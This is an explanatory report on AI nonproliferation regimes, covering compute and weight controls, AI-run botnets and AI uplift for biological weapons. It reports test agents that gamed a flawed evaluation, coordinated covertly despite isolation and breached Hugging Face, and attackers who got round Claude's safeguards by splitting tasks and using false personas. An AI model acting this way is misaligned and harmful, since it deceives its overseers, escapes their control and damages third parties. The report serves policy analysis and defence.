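# Nonproliferation regimes for AI research, compute and models, and whether they can be set up in time

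## What an AI nonproliferation regime would control, and why timing matters

A nonproliferation regime is the set of treaties, laws, inspections and supplier agreements that keep a dangerous technology from spreading to more actors. States have built such regimes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and, more loosely, for missiles. Researchers and some governments are now discussing one for artificial intelligence, because they worry that the most capable AI systems have, or may soon have, abilities that would be dangerous if everyone had them, such as running a botnet (a network of hijacked computers controlled by one operator) that adapts to the defences it meets, or helping someone without training make a biological weapon. These systems are expensive to build the first time but cheap to copy, so a regime would have to be early as well as effective.

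### The parts of a regime

The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Control Regimes*, a 2012 briefing for the US Congress, applies the word "regime" to everything that serves this purpose, from treaties down to national regulations. Five parts do most of the work, and the nuclear case has all of them:

- a rule: the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them
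- a controlled item: highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make, and the equipment for producing them
- suppliers who cooperate: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls
- inspection: visits by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that civilian material stays in civilian use, a practice called nuclear safeguards
- a penalty: mostly sanctions, which often depend for their effect on other countries joining in.

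Inspection is a separate job from withholding supplies. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, states and supplier groups, not the IAEA, apply export controls.

A regime can achieve something without all of these parts. The missile regime rests on an informal 1987 agreement and has no treaty or enforcement body. According to the Congressional Research Service, it probably helped block several missile programmes, though it did not stop those of North Korea and Iran. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have less than that. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither comes with enforcement or with verification, a way for each side to check that the other complies.

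### Research, compute and weights

Building an AI model takes algorithms, data and compute, the computing power used to train or run models. Researchers devise training methods and test them in experiments. The developer then applies the best methods to a very large body of data, using thousands of specialised chips or more. Training compute is usually measured as the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Training gradually adjusts a long list of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date.

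Compute is the easiest thing for a regime to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons: large clusters of chips are detectable, sellers can exclude a buyer, inspectors can measure computing power, and a few firms dominate production. This concentration makes chips a chokepoint, a scarce input through which states can control access to a technology. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. These details come from Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by researchers who think a pause in frontier training is feasible. They estimate that training a model well beyond the present frontier would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, but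 concede that training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive.

Weights are digital files that are easy to copy. Frontier models' weights run to terabytes, which may make theft somewhat easier to notice, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers reach the model only through its own service, while anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model can limit what users do by applying model safeguards: refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. (These are unrelated to nuclear safeguards, which are inspections.) Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor or ban users, and users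 can often train the refusals away.

Weights also get out without the developer's consent. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites, according to *AI governance challenges part 3* from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank. Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Stanford researchers did this in March 2023 for under $600, by training a LLaMA model on text from an OpenAI model. They took the result, Alpaca, offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for recreating it remained public.

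Research is even harder to control. An idea may amount to a few lines of code, people take it with them when they change jobs, and a second team can find it independently. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing capacity than the equivalent of eight H100s, a widely used AI chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at scale, so a serious test takes enough compute to attract notice, and perhaps tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, few enough to help inspectors. But AI systems are doing a growing share of research, and they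 are easier to copy and harder to detect than people.

A regime that did not control research would weaken over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they already have. What a regime controls also determines whose cooperation it needs. A few allied countries can do a lot to control chips but much less to control model weights, because Chinese laboratories are now "the global default for open-weight AI", according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

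### The three dates

For any one dangerous capability, three dates matter:

- F, when a closed frontier model first has it
- S, when actors nobody supervises can use it
- R, when a regime covering it is in force.

The regime can prevent the capability from spreading only if R comes before S, and even then the regime has to work.

Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developers to many actors, happens between F and S. A common measure is the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed frontier model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag for hacking skills at four to seven months.

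Suppose the lag is seven months, and that negotiating an agreement, passing the laws and hiring the inspectors takes five years. Governments would then have to start at least four years and five months before the capability exists. If they waited until a frontier model had it, they would finish that much too late. Five years may be optimistic. The nuclear regime took decades to build, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which also cites Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield's view that comparable AI institutions may take "years or decades". One way to save time is to extend existing controls. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a nonproliferation agreement for advanced chips that would build on current export controls.

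Nobody can date F or S precisely, though. Developers sometimes learn what a model can do only after they have released it, so the warning may start later than F. S differs from one actor to another, because the largest open-weight models take substantial compute and expertise to run and modify. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI), Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the added risk of misuse at the frontier. S can also arrive without a new release. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner raises the possibility that someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

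A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards, so S cannot be undone. AISI says this creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" where the model has dangerous capabilities. Weapons programmes are easier to reverse. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, and a state can hand over its centrifuges, but nobody can collect every copy of a file from the world's computer users. A late regime can still be useful, because each capability has its own three dates, and controls that come too late for one may be in time for the next.

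Releasing a model's weights may still be justified even though it is irreversible. Open weights let outsiders audit a model, let hospitals or ministries keep their data on their own machines, and let defenders study and adapt the tools that attackers may use. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. Restricting weights would give up some of these benefits, including for models that never turn out to be dangerous.

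### Frontier controls and fixed-capability controls

Toner distinguishes frontier controls, which apply to whatever is most advanced at the time, from fixed-capability controls, which aim to permanently deny one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox. The distinction matters because building the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper.

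Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. It also cites an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A control that moved with the frontier would have covered only the few companies running the largest clusters. A control fixed at the level of GPT-3 would have had to cover all 29 organisations, then hundreds, and eventually private individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land has it in the soil. In her view, chip export controls are useless against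 a person with eight chips in a basement but much more realistic against a rival trying to assemble hundreds of thousands.

The two dangers that come up most often, attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons, are of the fixed kind. A pathogen is no less deadly because a better model exists somewhere else. Some people reply that the frontier still matters most, because defenders with the newest model can protect against attackers with last year's. Toner grants that this can work to some extent in some cases. It seems more plausible for software, where a fix can go out in days, than for vaccines, which need testing, manufacturing and distribution.

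### Denial and delay

A regime may try to deny a capability indefinitely or only to delay its spread. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, because that time can be used to build defences. She rejects indefinite denial as a response to misuse but favours limited measures that lengthen the buffer.

Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability is less demanding than denying it, because a delay has to last only until defences are ready. Denial has to hold for as long as the danger lasts, against more actors each year. If the defences take eighteen months to build and the lag is seven months, another eleven would be enough, and companies could supply part of that by keeping new models closed for longer. The delay helps only if people use it to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues divide that work into avoiding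 harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. A company facing fraudulent emails written by AI, for example, might make its staff's contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the messages, and keep misleading files on its servers so that a thief cannot be sure what is genuine.

Older regimes often settled for delay as well. The Congressional Research Service describes delay as perhaps the next best option when states cannot soon remove another country's reasons for wanting a weapon. Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a powerful technology that has not spread widely. Only nine states have them. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that this is mainly because the vast majority of states weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against them. That explanation probably doesn't apply well to AI, because capable models, unlike warheads,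 have everyday uses for almost any business or university.

### What a regime might be for

People who favour AI nonproliferation want it for at least three reasons, and these call for different controls.

One aim is to stop misuse by non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much using AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Stopping this misuse calls for fixed-capability controls that apply to everyone, but most governments share the aim. Existing regimes treat it separately from the spread of weapons to states. *Other Cooperative Activities*, a guide from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every member state to criminalise proliferation and to refrain from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

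Another aim is to slow a rival state. Frontier controls on compute suit this aim well, and they require the suppliers' consent but not the rival's.

The last goal is to prevent loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This danger begins with the first developer, at F or before, so keeping the technology from others does not remove it, and the leaders would have to restrain themselves. The agreement that Scher takes as a starting point would therefore halt frontier research and large-scale training in the countries that sign, including those now ahead. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework for open-weight models because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does.

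These aims can conflict. A government that uses chip controls to hold a rival back will find it harder to persuade that rival to join an effort against terrorists or agree to a mutual halt. Toner also suspects that some advocates talk publicly about terrorists when they are at least as worried about AI takeover. Their listeners then hear a case for permanent, intrusive controls, when the advocates may want a delay of a year or two.

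### Support for controls often follows harm

Governments tend to tighten controls after something has gone wrong. In 2004 the world learned that the network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had already sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. According to the Congressional Research Service, the news prompted states to consider strengthening export controls and intercepting shipments.

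In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which asks for mandatory testing and for the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance. The United States and China did not sign. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) reports that the signatories cited, among other things, an incident in July in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

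That incident is comparatively favourable for a regime. The agents belonged to a company that was still testing them, so the alarm came from a developer's own systems and not from a model that anyone could download. An attack by criminals using an open-weight model would fall after S. It might produce far more political support, but by then no regime could recall the capability behind it.

The public can become uneasy about AI before a disaster happens. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October 2026 in which 64 per cent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. But they may hold that view because of jobs, inequality or data centres' electricity use, and the question did not cover whether they would accept inspections or limits on the models they can download.

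## Botnets and cyberattacks run by AI

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers. Operators use botnets mostly for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which the machines flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. Some also use them for advertising fraud or to mine cryptocurrency. Botnets give their operators computing power without a purchase, so a regime that controls who may buy chips does not directly restrict them.

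### Mirai and its copies

Three young men in the United States created the Mirai botnet in the summer of 2016, according to the Justice Department. It consisted of routers, cameras and video recorders. The software scanned the internet for devices that still had a factory-set password, tried logins from a list of 62, and installed itself wherever one worked. Each infected device then scanned for others.

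*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) follows the botnet's growth over seven months. Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in its first 20 hours. It held between 200,000 and 300,000 devices in September 2016 and briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November. Most of the devices had little computing power, but together they sent 623 gigabits per second at the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs. The company protecting his site from such attacks withdrew its support, according to *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* by Bursztein, one of the researchers.

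On 30 September 2016, one of Mirai's creators posted its source code on a criminal forum. Three weeks later, an attack on Dyn, a company whose servers translated website names into network addresses, kept many people from reaching Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. The attack came from a Mirai network that shared no control servers with the original. Another copy attacked Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company, 616 times. The man who ran that copy later admitted in court that a rival company had paid him $10,000. He also disabled some 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers, apparently by accident, because his software crashed devices he had meant to take over quietly. By the end of February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues had identified 33 separate control networks, though they could not tell whether each had a different operator.

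Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty in December 2017, more than fourteen months after the code came out, but their convictions did not remove the copies already in circulation. *Tracking Mirai variants* (Liu and Wang, 2018) had already analysed over 32,000 samples. *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mirai still made up 92.9 per cent of the distinct malware files that the security company Zscaler saw in attacks on its customers' internet-connected devices between September 2025 and August 2026. That figure comes from one company's customers and counts files, not infected devices, but it shows that the malware is still in use.

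Some copies of Mirai have grown much larger than the original. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as Mirai variants. Together they had infected more than three million devices, and some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). That is nearly 50 times the traffic that hit Krebs.

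Mirai is a small example of irreversible spread. The capability existed on 1 August 2016 (F, in the terms of the previous section) and anyone on the forum could use it from 30 September (S), so a regime would have had two months to act. The damage did not keep rising afterwards, even though the code was still circulating. Very few of the copycats built a botnet large enough to take down a major website, and the number of infected devices had fallen to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

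### What an adaptive botnet would need

Mirai could not rewrite itself, so people wrote its variants, and people still do most of the adapting in newer botnets. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, described one that had hijacked more than 3,400 servers since April 2026 to mine cryptocurrency. The infected machines derived the address of their control server from a poem on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026), the attacker edited the poem 11 times, and each edit sent the machines to a new server.

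In an adaptive AI botnet, a model would direct the compromised machines and change its methods as defenders responded, without waiting for human instructions. The model would have to find weaknesses in new targets, keep running for long periods, coordinate many copies of itself and obtain computing power. There is public evidence of some of these abilities, but not of a complete system operating on its own.

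The evidence is strongest for finding and exploiting weaknesses. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) disclosed an operation, labelled GTG-1002, that the company had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to The Hacker News (2025), the operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into some of them. The model searched for vulnerabilities, exploited them, collected passwords and extracted data. The operators got around its safeguards by splitting the attacks into separate tasks and giving the model false personas, according to MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods.

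Anthropic claimed that AI had performed 80 to 90 per cent of the GTG-1002 campaign. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that outside researchers doubted this. Even if the figure is right, it measures AI's share of the work and is little evidence of who made the important decisions. People chose the targets and supervised the operation. The campaign is good evidence that a model can carry out most steps of an intrusion, but only weak evidence that it can run a campaign alone. The operators also depended on a closed model, so Anthropic could ban their accounts.

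Some malware calls a language model while running. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LAMEHUG, which sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model hosted online and executed the commands it returned. This can make malware harder to recognise, because the commands can differ between victims' machines. But LAMEHUG used prewritten requests, so it could not form a new plan when defenders reacted, and it would stop working if the hosting service cut it off.

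A botnet that adapts for months would also have to replace the machines it loses. AISI measures a related ability, self-replication, which is a model's ability to set up working copies of itself on other computers. Models' success rate in these evaluations rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. AISI ran the tests in controlled settings, where no security team was trying to find and delete the copies, so the results cannot be used to predict how long a model that usually succeeds would last elsewhere. It might last a long time on neglected servers but only hours on a well-monitored network.

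### Agents working together: the Hugging Face incident

The best evidence on coordination comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent must break into software through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a "flag" as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. Mistakes in the test made some of their tasks impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages.

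About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in this way between 8 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found a rough division of labour. One agent acted as organiser and, while active, issued about a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result, and the group reached milestones that single agents could not have reached.

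Most of this effort went into fooling the program that scored the test. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part. METR concluded that their main purpose seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, not stealing the answers. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

Nobody had instructed the agents to cooperate, which makes the incident more worrying than a demonstration designed to show cooperation. But it lasted less than a week and was not a self-sustaining botnet, since OpenAI started the agents and the group grew when the company launched more batches on 10 and 11 July. Activity fell after many of the runs ended on 12 July, but METR could not establish why.

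METR's account also has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read in full, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, although METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The investigators did not examine a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so their report cannot show how far agents got in taking over its computers.

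### Running a model on stolen machines

If an adaptive botnet appeared before a nonproliferation regime was set up, it might undermine the regime by running on hijacked computers, outside any register of who owns advanced chips. Whether it could do this depends first on how much memory and speed a capable model needs.

An open-weight model with 671 billion weights, the size of a well-known model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fills 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight. If each camera or router in a botnet could spare 256 megabytes of memory, which is generous for a cheap device, holding one copy would take about 2,600 devices. A botnet as large as Mirai at its peak could in theory hold more than 200 copies.

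Speed is the main obstacle to running a large language model on a botnet. The model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a calculation that passes through the whole model. If the model were split across a chain of 2,600 devices and each handover took 20 milliseconds, one token would take 52 seconds, and a page of about 700 tokens would take some ten hours. Having many devices work on each step at once would shorten the chain, but they would have to exchange data constantly over home internet connections. Smaller models avoid the problem but are less capable.

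A more practical design would run the model on a few powerful servers and use the cameras and routers only to carry out its instructions. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so nine could hold the same weights, and two servers with eight chips each would have memory to spare for running the model. An attacker would therefore need about two suitable servers to run it, instead of thousands of weak devices.

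Criminals already break into servers that run AI software. Most victims of the poem botnet appeared to be running vulnerable versions of open-source AI tools, and Lumen believes such servers attract attackers partly because they give access to graphics chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* (2026). Some of these servers may not have been able to run a large model, because one of the main targets, LiteLLM, only forwards requests to models elsewhere, and another converts documents to PDF. The consultancy Ankura (2026) puts the peak at about 800 active servers a day. The attackers used them to mine cryptocurrency and find new victims, and none of the published accounts describes a model directing the campaign.

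A register of chips would do little against such theft, because a hijacked server stays in its data centre under its lawful owner's name. An inspector who counted the chips would find them all present, and would need to know what they were running to detect the theft. Owners are better placed to notice, since a large model running on their most expensive machines slows other work, but the mining campaign shows that many don't notice quickly or don't secure their servers.

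A botnet of scattered servers could run an existing model but could hardly train a new frontier one, which takes far more chips. A later regime that limited frontier training would therefore still be mostly effective. It would also slow the botnet's improvement, because its operators would have to wait for someone to release or lose better weights. A regime meant to deny a fixed level of hacking ability would be much less effective. Once an open-weight model had that ability, which AISI's measurements suggest happens within months, the regime would have to police every server able to run the model.

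### Patching, takedowns and AI-assisted defence

Defenders have reduced botnets before without controlling the software. Between September 2016 and February 2017, Mirai infections fell by 98.5 per cent on Telefónica Colombia's network and by 90.2 per cent on that of the Vietnamese company VNPT. Antonakakis and colleagues think this suggests that some network operators acted. A wave of infections at Deutsche Telekom also subsided after the company patched its customers' routers. In both cases, a few large firms could probably protect many people who would never have updated their devices themselves.

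Patches often reach the remaining devices late or never. Zscaler recorded attempts to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers, and some devices stay in use long after the manufacturer stops supporting them. In April 2026 the developers of LiteLLM released a probable fix for the flaw behind the poem botnet, but the campaign was still infecting new servers when Lumen published its findings that autumn. Some devices are already vulnerable when they are sold. In November 2026 Google disrupted a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android devices and linked the hidden access in their built-in software to a maker of television boxes, according to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026).

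Takedowns target the control servers instead. In the March 2026 operation, American investigators seized domains and virtual servers, while Canadian and German authorities pursued the operators. Seizing servers can cut off millions of infected devices from their operators at once, but the devices remain infected and vulnerable to the next operator. Exposing how a botnet spreads can also help. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that KimWolf's spread slowed "somewhat" after a security firm published the flaw it exploited. A model that could set up new control servers within minutes would make takedowns harder. But defenders could also target the few machines powerful enough to run the model, which would be harder to replace than infected cameras.

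AI can also speed up defence. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, argues that export controls and company safeguards cannot keep up with software that is easy to copy, and that governments should fund AI systems that detect and respond to attacks. He points to the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which automated systems found and patched software vulnerabilities. Developers can also let defenders use a new model before the public can, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing.

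*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the falling cost of dangerous AI systems, leaves open whether attackers or defenders would win when both have strong AI, but expects attackers to have the advantage against the old, poorly patched systems that essential services depend on. A model can write a fix for such a system in minutes, but someone still has to test and install it, and the manufacturer may no longer exist. After the Mirai botnet, Bursztein recommended requiring manufacturers to drop default passwords and make devices update themselves. Governments can impose both rules without knowing which model attackers will use or waiting for an international agreement.

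## AI help with biological weapons

A biological weapon uses a microbe or a toxin (a poison that an organism produces) to cause illness or death. Someone has to make the weapon in a laboratory, whereas an AI model can carry out most of a cyberattack using only computers. Governments can therefore also intervene by controlling materials and equipment, even after the AI models that might help an attacker have spread.

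### What has kept biological weapons rare

An attacker needs knowledge, hands-on skill, materials and equipment. Much of the knowledge is in published research, which governments have found hard to restrict, as in the dispute over publishing bird flu experiments. Skill is harder to get from reading. Laboratory workers learn much of it by practising or watching a colleague, including how to keep cells free of contamination and how to tell when they are unhealthy. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, because the people who have it cannot fully write it down.

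The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of how these barriers work. Before it attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, Aum tried to make weapons from anthrax bacteria and a bacterial toxin. The cult had plenty of money and expertise, yet its biological weapons seem to have caused no casualties, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), which blames some mixture of delusion, a short attention span, bungling and possible sabotage. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* puts more weight on technical obstacles, concluding that dangerous strains are hard to acquire and that spreading an agent widely enough to kill many people is a major hurdle.

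A capable model could have helped Aum most with knowledge, by answering questions and pointing out mistakes in its plans. It might have helped somewhat with practical skills, since current models can comment on photographs of an experiment. It could not have supplied a pathogen or a working laboratory. It is harder to judge whether it could have made up for the cult's disorganisation, though people already use AI to keep long projects on track.

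Aum is only one case, and a group with the same resources and better discipline might have got further. The main study of Aum's programme, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), draws on interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the cult a key data point for judging the risk of bioterrorism because there are so few others.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

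The best direct evidence on uplift comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience could use an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no protocols, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

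The five tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it,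 though an increase is more probable.

For the three central tasks together, the same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group's success rate was 6.6 per cent, so the rate with AI would be about 8.7 per cent, and plausibly anything from 4.6 to 15.5 per cent. A large effect is therefore unlikely for those models and users, but a modest one is quite possible.

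Some of the other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and reagents, errors that novices would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure conveys more tacit knowledge than reading an explanation. The AI group's confidence that the models were helping fell between the second week and the eighth.

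The trial cannot set an upper limit on what models can do in late 2026. Better models tend to make fewer errors like the wrong sequences and reagents, and newer models can also work with specialised software. The difficulty of learning manual skills has probably changed less. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial did not include trained biologists, who can spot bad answers and ask better questions. Participants also did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one process, which are some of the hardest parts of a real project. A novice working alone would presumably have done worse, with or without AI.

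Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. Trials take months to run and longer to analyse, so their results usually describe models that developers have already replaced. The earlier trial ended in August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026.

### The developers' own findings

Developers publish judgements about their newest models much sooner. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers help to more capable groups with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

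Anthropic treats CB-1 as a threshold that its strongest models may have reached. In May 2025 the company said it could not rule out such an ability in Claude Opus 4, and it added stricter filters and security as a precaution. It has kept similar safeguards on its strongest models in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reports that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concludes that the model had not reached CB-2. OpenAI made a judgement similar to Anthropic's on CB-1 in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

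These findings are consistent with the trial, even though Claude Opus 4 was one of the models its participants could use. Anthropic had concluded only that it could not rule out substantial help from the model, and the trial could not rule out a moderate effect.

All of these judgements are self-reported. The developer designs or chooses the tests, decides what counts as reaching the threshold, and withholds some details because they could help an attacker. A company has a commercial reason to play down a danger that would delay a release, but it may also gain from a reputation for very powerful models. Outside review would help with both problems. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, examined an unredacted version of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and described its review as the first of its kind, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous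 Gain-of-Function Research* noted. Governments that wanted to base a regime on such thresholds would need routine reviews like this for every developer.

A threshold finding also leads to effective safeguards only while the ability is confined to closed models.

### Models trained on biological data

Besides language models, there is concern about models trained directly on DNA or protein sequences, which biologists use to predict the effect of a mutation or propose a new sequence. These models are mainly useful to people who already know what to ask for and can test the output, so they are more likely to extend what experts can do than to turn novices into experts.

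Many biological AI models are open-weight. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, models DNA from across the living world, and anyone can download its weights. ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, has a small open version and larger closed ones. Biological models take far less compute to train than frontier language models, so a limit on training compute set high enough to leave ordinary research alone would probably miss most of them.

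The developers of both models tried to reduce the danger by excluding data. Evo 2 was trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants), and as a result it performs poorly on those viruses. The open version of ESM3 was trained without viral sequences and listed toxins. Most biologists lose little from this approach, since a model trained without these data can still be useful for studying bacteria or human genes, but virologists lose more, including those who work on vaccines.

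Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, can restore some of the ability that developers removed. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. The model then made better predictions about related viruses it had not seen. Its ability to recognise variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity remained weak, with a score of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But this was a first attempt, and the sequences the developers left out are in public databases.

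The effects of data exclusion may last longer in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the text they used to train models. The models still lacked the knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of text about those threats. But they could use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, and an AI agent with a search tool might find that information itself. The models were also small, with about 7 billion weights, so the result may not hold for frontier models. In both cases, excluding data seems to delay attackers and add to their work, and developers have to do it before they train and release a model.

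### Screening DNA orders

Controls on synthetic DNA can still work after a model has spread. Scientists routinely order custom DNA from companies, and anyone who wanted to build a pathogen from its sequence would also need a source of DNA. This makes DNA synthesis a chokepoint for biology, as chip production is for AI.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who works in the industry, describes how a company checks an order for DNA. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match of concern, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a 2024 US framework defined a match of concern as one where the closest known sequence belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism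 has an identical sequence.

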